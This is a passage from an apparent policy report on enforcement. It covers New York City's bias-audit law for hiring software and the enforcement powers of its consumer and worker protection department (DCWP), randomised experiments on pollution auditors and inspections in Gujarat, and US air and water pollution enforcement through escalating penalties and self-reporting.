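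New York City's building enforcement has the opposite problem, because neighbours can easily see construction work and report it. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025), a separate office from the State Comptroller, found that anonymous 311 calls prompted almost all of the Department of Buildings' enforcement. Seven of the ten districts with the highest total fines were in low-income communities. CityLand, a New York land-use publication, reports that homeowners in mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods received significant fines, often for unpermitted alterations or through default judgments, which a tribunal issues when the owner doesn't respond.

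The totals could reflect bias among callers, more unpermitted work in those districts, or more owners who missed a hearing. An agency that inspects only where callers send it can't distinguish between these explanations, because it never sees the buildings that nobody reports. A modest number of random inspections would give it a comparison, and DCWP could also randomly inspect employers that have jobs in the city.

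A large number of complaints doesn't guarantee enforcement either. Tenants notice immediately when the heating fails, and they report it. But according to CityLand, a 2025 City Comptroller report found that the city's housing department had failed to respond adequately to many heat complaints for seven winters in a row.

### Whether DCWP may search on its own

Sources disagree about whether DCWP was allowed to look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation or discovery. Timko and Schmidt report that, according to the Comptroller's audit, the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely uses it. The legal texts mostly support the Comptroller's reading of the law.

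New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) sets penalties, lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations, and preserves whatever rights applicants already have to sue. It grants no power to investigate or inspect, but it doesn't require a complaint before enforcement. The investigative power comes from the New York City Charter, the city's equivalent of a constitution. Section 2203(f) authorises the commissioner of the department that enforces the law to serve subpoenas, take testimony and conduct investigations in response to complaints "or upon his or her own initiative". *Null Compliance* is therefore right about the text of Local Law 144, but the Charter gives the department wider powers.

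When DCWP proposed its rules for Local Law 144, it cited the Charter subsection that grants these powers as part of its rulemaking authority. So an employer doesn't seem to have a strong argument that the powers apply only to the functions the Charter lists, such as enforcing labour laws, and that a rule about auditing software is not a labour law.

A subpoena could also settle whether the law covers a particular employer, which outside researchers can't determine. In a set of slides, *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), DCWP advised employers to keep records of every electronic tool they used in hiring, how they used it, and what other methods they used to evaluate candidates. Such records could show whether the software's score outweighed everything else. Employers didn't have to follow this advice, so some may have no records to hand over, and others may have written theirs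 with the legal test in mind. Interviews with recruiters would help to check the records.

The penalty clause may also be stronger than it first appears. It makes failure to give "any notice to a candidate" a separate violation, so DCWP could argue that each uninformed candidate counts as one. At $500 each, 1,000 candidates would bring the penalty to $500,000. DCWP would have to win that argument, but the wording gives it a reasonable case.

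### A new commissioner

Soon after the audit, in January 2026, Sam Levine became DCWP's commissioner under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had previously run the FTC's consumer protection bureau. WilmerHale reports that Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. A new Research and Analytics Division gives it more capacity for complex investigations that rely on data. DCWP's claim that its resources are limited is therefore less convincing than it was in 2025.

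So far the department's best-known results have been in other areas, where workers or consumers stand to get money back. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early initiatives against hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers and plans to use analytics in wage enforcement. According to Fox Rothschild's *NYC Fast Food and Retail Employers Pay Nearly $2 Million to Settle*, the administration has won more than $8.5 million in restitution under the city's scheduling law.

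In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement, and WilmerHale advises companies to take an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

City sources show no sign of a case yet. DCWP's 2025 figures list 11 cases filed, ten about time off and one about scheduling, with no separate line for the hiring law. In August 2026 the department's page on the law mentioned no case, penalty or change to the 2023 rules. The page is weak evidence, because the department had not updated its statement that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023 and might not have added a case either. But a department that wants to deter employers has good reason to publicise its first penalty. The rule proposals that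 WilmerHale describes in November 2026 deal with hidden fees and chatbots, not bias audits.

Past audits give mixed evidence on whether DCWP will keep its promises to the Comptroller. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the State Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on the government's own use of AI. But the New York City Comptroller's *Annual Audit Report FY2023* credits DCWP with strengthening its enforcement of the paid sick leave law after an earlier audit. The sick leave audit involved the same department, so it is probably the better guide to whether DCWP will improve its procedures. It is less useful for predicting whether better procedures will be enough, because workers know when they haven't received sick pay.

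## Pollution inspectors and auditors in Gujarat: two field experiments

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, regulated its pollution auditors more strictly than New York regulates its bias auditors. The state certified them, limited how long they could keep a client, and could shut a factory that filed no audit, but the audits were still unreliable. Starting in 2009, four economists ran two randomised experiments with the state's pollution regulator. One changed how auditors got their clients and pay, and the other doubled the number of government inspections.

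### The old audit system

In 1995, farmers took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to commission outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiments. The audits supplemented inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few staff to inspect every polluting plant.

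Under the rules described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

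But the plants chose and paid their auditors, as employers do in New York. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. An auditor known for leniency could also expect more business.

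The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board ignored them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### Four changes for the auditors

The auditor experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules differed in four ways:

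- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
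- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy score was the average gap between the auditor's readings and the back-checks. The researchers first divided each gap by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of that pollutant's back-check readings, to put all pollutants on the same scale. The bonus left average pay at 45,000 rupees.

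The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment shows how auditors behave when the client doesn't pay them, but not whether plants would willingly pay into such a pool.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

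### False reports

The clearest example is particulate matter from boiler chimneys, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

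The back-check readings didn't bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had saved money by cleaning up just enough to pass, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, so neither explains the bunching in the auditors' readings. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some of the invented readings made plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

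The next table covers all the pollutants, with approximate shares calculated from the article's regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

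False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about five. Some auditors evidently still underreported pollution, since their readings continued to cluster below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new scheme. Existing auditors in Gujarat reported much more accurately once their incentives changed, which suggests that a regulator may be able to improve bad audits without finding new auditors.

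### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' own research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants combined. In the article, only water pollution clearly fell. The overall estimate is imprecise, and a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for much of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

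The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board mostly reserved severe penalties for them. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, so a slightly dirty plant had little to fear from an accurate report. For readings above ten times the limit, the board did so more than 70% of the time. About a tenth of the plants that filed audits had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the experiment.

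The penalty F in the deterrence condition was close to zero for small violations, so raising the detection probability p hardly changes the expected penalty, p × F, for plants with small violations.

The new rules did not lead more plants to file audits. About 70% of plants under the new rules filed a report each year, compared with 74% in the first year and 64% in the second under the old rules. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some plants that didn't file were exempt or had closed, and others chose to risk a penalty. The results also suggest that especially dirty plants under the old rules tended not to file. New York employers similarly have reason to withhold damaging bias audits. Independent auditors make the filed reports more accurate, but the regulator still has to pursue plants that don't file.

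Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive", partly because the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant under the new rules got all three at once. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part alone.

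The bonus came a year later, and this timing offers some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling season by season, presumably because plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules. But the researchers had also used each auditor's first-year readings to show how the score worked. Auditors who saw that someone had compared their numbers with a second measurement might have become more careful even without a bonus.

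Back-checks alone may make auditors report more accurately. Auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants, possibly because they realised it could happen again.

The higher fee alone can't explain the result. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old price. On average, an auditor who started measuring honestly would have been about 5,000 rupees worse off, while one who took the higher fee and kept inventing numbers would have been 21,000 better off. Yet auditors reported higher pollution in the first year, when nobody had announced a penalty for inaccuracy. They may have expected the board to drop them from the scheme, or strike them off, if the back-checks exposed them.

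Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor still has reason to skip it. This economic argument is plausible, but it is not a result of the experiment.

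### Doubling the inspections

The second experiment ran at the same time and covered 960 plants, including those in the auditor study. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the experiment doubled the inspection rate for half the plants and that the researchers chose the extra visits at random.

In the year before the study, the board inspected about 40% of the plants less often than the law required. According to J-PAL's summary of the project, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each plant in the treated group got at least one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The project hired recently retired board staff to help, and visits rose from about two a year to four.

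The extra visits found violations. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report to 3ie, notes that the board cited the treated plants more often and threatened more of them with closure. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 3.7 percentage points, from about 61%, and even that result was statistically weak. The researchers' preliminary estimate was that pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from no change.

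One reason is that a citation by itself costs a plant nothing. The board's usual responses, in increasing severity, were a letter, a citation, a notice of closure and an order to close. These steps could take months. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) follows one plant that the board inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the following January. The plant installed equipment, but the board judged it inadequate and ordered a second closure in May. The case ended in late June. Most cases never went that far. Officials left the plant alone at about 83% of the points where they could have taken another step. Installing pollution equipment cost $17,000 on average, so a plant had good reason to wait to see whether the board would follow up.

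The officials who decided on sanctions didn't know whether a report came from an extra inspection or an ordinary one, and they seem to have treated both alike. So the weak effect doesn't mean the board ignored the new reports.

Shortly before the final survey, the board also sent some of the plants a letter restating their duty to meet the limits, but the researchers found no significant effect. The plants had dealt with the board for years, so they probably already knew the law, unlike some New York employers.

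### Random and targeted visits

The other reason is that random visits found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose itself, and extreme violators were the ones the board punished.

When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated heavily on those it expected to be dirtiest. These could receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. The board had some idea which plants were dirty. In the year after the study, it made more visits to plants that the researchers had measured as dirty, although it had never seen those measurements. This held even after the researchers accounted for the board's own recent readings, so its staff must have been using other information.

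The experiment added inspections and took away the choice of where to send them in one step, so it can't show directly how much targeting is worth. The economists built a model to estimate this. In the model, the board sees part of each plant's pollution and distributes a fixed number of inspections so as to reduce the total as much as possible. Each plant then decides whether to run its cleaning equipment, which it does if

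cost of running it < number of inspections × penalty avoided per inspection

The economists used the board's records to estimate how expected penalties rise with pollution, and the experiment to estimate how plants respond to inspections. They then simulated assigning the same number of inspections at random, and found that the board's own choice of plants reduced pollution three times as much.

A hypothetical example shows why the gap can be so large. Suppose running the equipment costs a plant $2,000 a year, and each inspection carries an avoidable expected penalty of $1,500 for a very dirty plant and $200 for a borderline one. With two inspections a year, running the equipment would save the dirty plant $3,000 in expected penalties and the borderline plant $400, so only the dirty plant turns it on. That plant also has more pollution to remove. If the equipment halves emissions, a plant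 emitting ten times the limit cuts its emissions by five times the limit, while a plant emitting 1.5 times the limit would cut them by only 0.75 times the limit.

Sending every inspector to the dirtiest plants would also be a mistake, because some cleaner plants can cut pollution cheaply. In the simulations, a poorly informed regulator does best by concentrating its visits on the few plants that look worst, while a better informed regulator does best by spreading them more widely. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the board's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

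The threefold figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that the board targets inspections to cut pollution. Discretion would be less useful at an agency that used it to spare friends or collect bribes. A regulator also needs information to choose its targets. Gujarat's board had years of inspection records, while New York's DCWP knows of few employers that use hiring software beyond those that have published an audit. Random inspections would at first be more useful in New York than in Gujarat, because DCWP could use the results to decide where to inspect next.

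### Comparing the two results

The two experiments don't clearly show that improving audits works better than adding inspections. According to the supplement, the auditor reform raised the share of readings within the limit by about 2.9 percentage points, slightly less than the 3.7 points from extra inspections. The reform seemed to reduce average pollution more, by 0.21 standard deviations against about 0.1 for extra inspections, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

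The two results are still consistent, because a firm changes its behaviour when the regulator is likely both to learn of a serious violation and to punish it. Honest audits showed the board pollution that the old reports had hidden, and the worst of those plants had reason to expect closure. The random inspections mostly found smaller violations, and the board rarely did more about these than write to the plant. The inspections must also have reached some very dirty plants, but the board was already visiting many of those often.

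The auditor study doesn't show that the board punished plants based on the new reports. Plants may have cleaned up because they expected the board to punish them. The High Court's ruling in 2010, the second year of the experiment, could have made punishment seem more likely.

Hiring more inspectors at an agency such as DCWP could therefore easily produce little more than extra warning letters, unless employers that ignore them are penalized.

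### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but the board also needed the High Court's permission, which it didn't get until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants across the state, so neither the plants nor the board's staff choose the auditors. Plants pay a fixed price.

According to 3ie, the board had not introduced the back-checks as of 2019. Officials were still reading audit reports in the office and had not sent academic experts to repeat the measurements on site. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects that the board lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors resisted the change. J-PAL's case study, last updated in 2022, presents the reform as a success and doesn't mention the missing back-checks.

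The statewide scheme is therefore a weaker version of the one that worked in the experiment. If the economists are right that the parts depend on each other, auditors may again be able to take the fee and invent readings, although they can no longer win clients by being lenient. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports measuring false readings or emissions under the statewide scheme, so it shouldn't be credited with the experiment's 80% fall in false reports.

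Other states have been slow to adopt the model, even though the national environment ministry has recommended it. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but had changed nothing as of 2019. Neither state had an existing system of outside auditors or a court order requiring one.

Gujarat has since tried a method that relies less on auditors. In Surat, instruments in factory chimneys send live readings of particulate emissions to the regulator. J-PAL reports that plants in a trading scheme built on these readings cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with plants under ordinary regulation. The comparison plants had the instruments too, so this result does not measure the effect of the instruments alone.

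### Back-checking an algorithm audit

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The back-check is the hardest part to transfer. It worked in Gujarat because two teams using the same method at the same chimney should get roughly the same number. Emissions vary from day to day, but this variation averages out over many readings, so a persistent gap in the plant's favour suggests that the auditor is misreporting.

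A New York bias audit comes fairly close to meeting this condition. The impact ratio is a defined calculation, so a second auditor with the same applicant records should get the same result. This check would expose the auditors who generated scores with a random number function. The records would have to come straight from the employer's or vendor's system, because a second auditor who gets them from the first can only confirm the arithmetic.

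Honest auditors could still get different ratios where the rules leave them a choice, such as which period to use or which employers to pool. A regulator would have to fix these choices before it could treat a gap between two audits as evidence of dishonesty. Even then, a back-check would repeat any weakness in the official method. If the rules let auditors average warehouse and finance jobs together, the second audit would hide the same differences as the first.

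The firm can also influence what both auditors see. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution-control equipment that day, but the back-checks were unannounced. For hiring software, the checker could pick a past month without warning and ask for every score from that month. This works only if the law requires employers to keep such records, and New York's DCWP only advises them to.

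Many algorithm audits have no agreed number to check the results against. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice because they chose different questions or set different thresholds for what counts as safe. Paying auditors to match a second opinion could then teach them to guess what the checker will say. A regulator could still check whether the auditor ran the tests it described and whether the saved outputs match the report. These checks would catch fabrication, a large part of the problem in Gujarat, but not poor judgment.

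Bunching is a cheaper warning sign. If published impact ratios clustered just above 0.8, DCWP would have reason to look more closely at the auditors. It could not penalise them on that basis alone, because employers might have adjusted their tools to score just above that threshold, and researchers in Gujarat needed back-checks to rule out innocent explanations for bunching.

Central assignment and payment of auditors require a list of the firms that must have an audit, though they don't require physical measurement. Gujarat's board had no definitive list, so the researchers started with 633 plants that seemed to qualify and dropped 160 after collecting more details. They could tell whether a plant qualified from what it made, how much wastewater it produced and where the water went. In New York, coverage depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, so an agency would have to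 find out which employers are covered before it could assign auditors to them.

A similar scheme for AI would also need enough qualified auditors and a sensible fee. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, and more volunteered than the experiment could use. The researchers could set the fee from standard charges for taking samples, but the work in an algorithm audit varies much more with the system. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client operates, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor to that client for more than a year.

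The last obstacle is that Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias. Gujarat limits how much a plant may pollute, so a truthful audit there could lead directly to closure. DCWP could not penalise an employer for what a more honest audit revealed, although applicants and their lawyers would have better evidence. Employers with biased tools might become less willing to publish their audits, since they could no longer count on a lenient auditor.

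## US air and water pollution law: self-reporting, escalating penalties and citizen suits

Gujarat's pollution board answered most violations with letters, so plants had little reason to act on what inspectors found. US law puts more pressure on violators. Factories report much of their own pollution, regulators treat repeat violators more harshly than first-time ones, and residents can sue when the government does nothing.

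### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator explains the rule and asks the firm to fix the problem. If the firm refuses, the regulator sends a formal warning, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. If the firm starts complying, the regulator returns to milder treatment. The base is wide because Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end there.

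They argued that firms break rules for different reasons, which the regulator usually can't tell apart in advance. Some managers want to obey but don't know how, while others obey only when it's in their interest. A regulator that fines everyone at once alienates the willing managers, who may then do only the legal minimum. One that only persuades won't change how the others behave. If the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates when a firm refuses to comply, the firm's response shows which treatment it needs.

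The argument also depends on the regulator and the firm meeting again. Suppose breaking a rule saves a firm 10 this year but leads to strict treatment next year that costs it an extra 12. The firm will comply only if it expects the regulator to return and remember the violation. Ayres and Braithwaite took this reasoning from the political scientist John Scholz, who described enforcement as a repeated game in which the regulator does best by cooperating first, punishing a firm that cheats, and forgiving it once it complies. They added that having a severe sanction as a last resort makes early persuasion more effective, because the firm knows what refusal could lead to.

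Critics, including Robert Baldwin and Julia Black in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), have objected that many regulators rarely deal with the same firm twice. Defenders can reply that a regulator may escalate within a single case, and that agencies can share records of past violations. But someone has to keep those records, and New York's DCWP did not check whether employers had fixed the problems it found.

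Starting with persuasion is also dangerous if a plant is about to release toxic gas. Ayres and Braithwaite held that regulators should try persuasion first unless the risk is serious enough to justify skipping it. This is reasonable, but it requires the regulator to judge how serious the risk is before it has dealt with the firm.

A harder problem is that firms may not believe the regulator will use its harshest penalties. A regulator may never dare to close a town's largest employer, and a firm that knows this can ignore its warnings. The usual response is to add intermediate sanctions, such as larger fines or a partial suspension, so that the regulator always has a next step it is willing to take.

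Some lawyers object that two firms can receive different penalties for the same violation because one was more cooperative. Criminal courts similarly give lighter sentences for guilty pleas. A regulator can publish its rules for escalation in advance, though officials would still have some room for favouritism.

Under the pyramid, every firm also seems able to commit one offence without penalty. An economic model from a few years earlier shows how this leniency can help a regulator and what its drawbacks are.

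### Harrington's model

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply much of the time. *Regulatory dealing* calls this the Harrington paradox, after the economist Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator treats firms differently depending on what it found at earlier inspections.

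Suppose complying costs a firm 10 a year and the fine is 20. If the regulator inspects each firm with a probability of 30% a year, the expected fine is 0.3 × 20 = 6. Since 6 is less than 10, no firm complies.

Now the regulator divides the firms into two groups:

- It inspects the ordinary group at 10% and charges no fine, but moves any violator it finds to the watched group.
- It inspects the watched group at 50% and fines violators 20. It releases one in five of the firms it finds clean back to the ordinary group.

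A watched firm that breaks the law faces an expected fine of 0.5 × 20 = 10, the same as the cost of complying. But if it complies, it also has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance each year of returning to the ordinary group, where it can save money again. Complying is therefore the better choice, and the firm complies.

In the long run, a firm has three sensible plans to choose from.

| Plan | Average cost per year |
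|---|---|
| Always comply | 10 |
| Never comply | 10, because the firm ends up in the watched group for good |
| Comply only while watched | 5 |

The cheapest plan for firms is to comply only while they are in the watched group, so they do that. Each year, 10% of the ordinary firms move to the watched group and 10% of the watched firms move back, so about half of the firms are in each group at any time. Compliance is therefore 50% instead of zero, while the average inspection rate is still 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. The regulator never collects a fine, because watched firms comply. This fits the observation that the EPA gets compliance while penalising few firms.

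The prospect of release makes the fine a much stronger deterrent. On its own, a 50% chance of a fine of 20 leads firms to comply only if compliance costs less than 10. When watched firms can be released, they comply at any cost below 20, because they bear that cost only half the time. The limit of 20 applies to firms that weigh future costs the same as present ones, and it is lower for impatient firms.

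The example assumes that all firms have the same costs and that the regulator knows them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold without these assumptions. Suppose that three quarters of the firms could comply for 4 instead of 10. Under uniform inspections at 30%, those firms always comply, because 4 is less than the expected fine of 6, and overall compliance is 75%. With two groups, a first offence carries no fine, so those firms save money by complying only while they are in the more closely watched group, and overall compliance falls to 50%.

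Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two inspection groups like Harrington's, and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. The paradox also has a possible explanation other than Harrington's mechanism. Under *regulatory dealing*, the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others.

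### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, is fairly close to Harrington's scheme. Regulators classify a plant with serious or repeated violations as a high priority violator, which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. The plant leaves that status only when it has resolved every outstanding violation.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that entered this status in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other compounds. The next year it had a minor release similar to earlier ones, but this time the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

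The study covered about 108,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. The table gives averages per plant and quarter.

| Status | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

Fines could rise down the table simply because the worst plants commit the worst violations. The economists therefore modeled each plant's decision to invest in pollution control. They estimated how strongly plants wanted to avoid inspections, fines and priority status by comparing investment across regions and industries with different enforcement practices. On average, plants treated an investment as equivalent to a $480,000 fine. They treated being a high priority violator for a quarter as equivalent to a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines.

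In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) then simulated a system that fined regular and high priority violators equally. In the published version, they estimate that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that regulators would have to impose 519% more in fines to keep pollution at its existing level.

These numbers depend heavily on how the model treats differences between plants. In the working paper, which had a nearly identical headline result, removing escalation raises the share of plants that are high priority violators from 1.3% to 30%, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. If the model assumes that all plants have the same costs, the share rises only to 4.8% and damage rises by about 21%, and even that estimate is imprecise. Escalation probably helps, but the 164% figure is a poor guide to how much it would help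 elsewhere.

Differences between plants make escalation more valuable in this study but can undermine it in Raymond's. Both can be true because Harrington's ordinary group faces no fine, whereas regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act fine even regular violators. That gives plants that can clean up cheaply a reason to do so early, and the heavier penalties fall on plants that hold out.

Making the penalties steeper would achieve little. In the working paper's simulation, doubling fines for high priority violators cut pollution damage by less than 3%. A regulator therefore has much more to gain from introducing escalating penalties than from making existing ones steeper.

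Publicity may also have put pressure on repeat violators. The EPA kept an internal watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. Reporters obtained the list through freedom of information requests and published it, which seems to have brought the plants more attention from local politicians and environmental groups. The EPA dropped the list in 2014.

### How one plant's fine affects its neighbours

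A fine can deter firms that never receive one. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. They compared how often mills exceeded their water pollution limits in the year after a regulator fined any mill in the same state with how often they did so at other times. They adjusted for differences between mills and for inspectors' tendency to visit likely violators.

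Fines averaged only $48,000, but one additional fine cut the probability of a violation at mills across the state by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. The fined mill improved hardly more than the others, so mills had evidently seen others fined and raised their estimate of p, the detection probability in the deterrence model.

The result rests on just 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 regulators. A state that fined a mill may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, and neighbouring mills may have responded to those changes. Violations were also already rare, with a little over 2% of mills in violation in an average month, so a 64% cut would bring that below 1%. DCWP has imposed hardly any penalties, so a first well-publicised one might change employers' expectations more. But a restaurant chain may never hear that the city has fined a bank, whereas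 mills in the same industry and state hear about each other's fines.

Shimshack and Ward found no effect from formal orders and notices without a fine. This counts against the lower steps of the pyramid, though not decisively. Their sample included only 44 such actions, too few to rule out a modest benefit, and they did not measure informal persuasion such as phone calls. Ayres and Braithwaite never claimed that a warning works without a credible threat of a penalty, and regulators in this sample punished few of the violations they knew about.

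### Whether plants report honestly

Shimshack and Ward could study the mills month by month because the mills reported their own discharges. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge into a river or lake. The permit sets limits for each pollutant, and large plants must measure their discharges and file the results every month. The regulator therefore learns about violations even when no inspector visits.

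Companies have a reason to report less pollution than their plants release. The Act makes knowingly false reporting a crime, with up to two years in prison for a first offence. Employees who falsify figures to save the company a fine therefore risk prison themselves, which gives them a personal reason to report accurately.

Shimshack and Ward tested the reports' accuracy by checking whether mills reported more pollution in months when an inspector was present. Reported pollution would have jumped in those months if mills told the truth only under observation, but it did not. They also found no sign that mills skipped reports when their pollution was high. These tests could miss a mill that cleaned up just for the inspection, and inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand. Inspectors took samples in only about 40% of inspections. This evidence supports the reports, but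 it is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, where surprise back-checks independently measured the same chimneys.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

Besides regulating individual plants, the EPA sets limits on the amount of fine particles in each county's air. Many of the government's monitoring sites measure only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes a year ahead, so people can know exactly when the air will be measured.

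*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that measured pollution once every six days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so they can't easily explain the gap. The gap disappeared after a monitor closed, and sites that measured every day showed no gap.

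The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had been clean. People seem to have cut pollution on monitored days mainly when a bad reading could have put the county in breach.

Local governments may have helped lower pollution on monitored days. A county that breaches the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway funding, so its officials have reason to want low readings. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less. Zou could not observe what individual factories did, and the satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m.

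Pollution monitors can also go offline when a reading would be inconvenient. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas whose shutdowns looked strategic.

Measuring every day would remove the opportunity, but by a 1993 estimate it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six. Unannounced dates would in principle be a cheaper remedy, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because random dates would have been harder to administer.

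An employer that knew in advance which months its bias audit would cover could likewise give the software's scores less influence in those months.

### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

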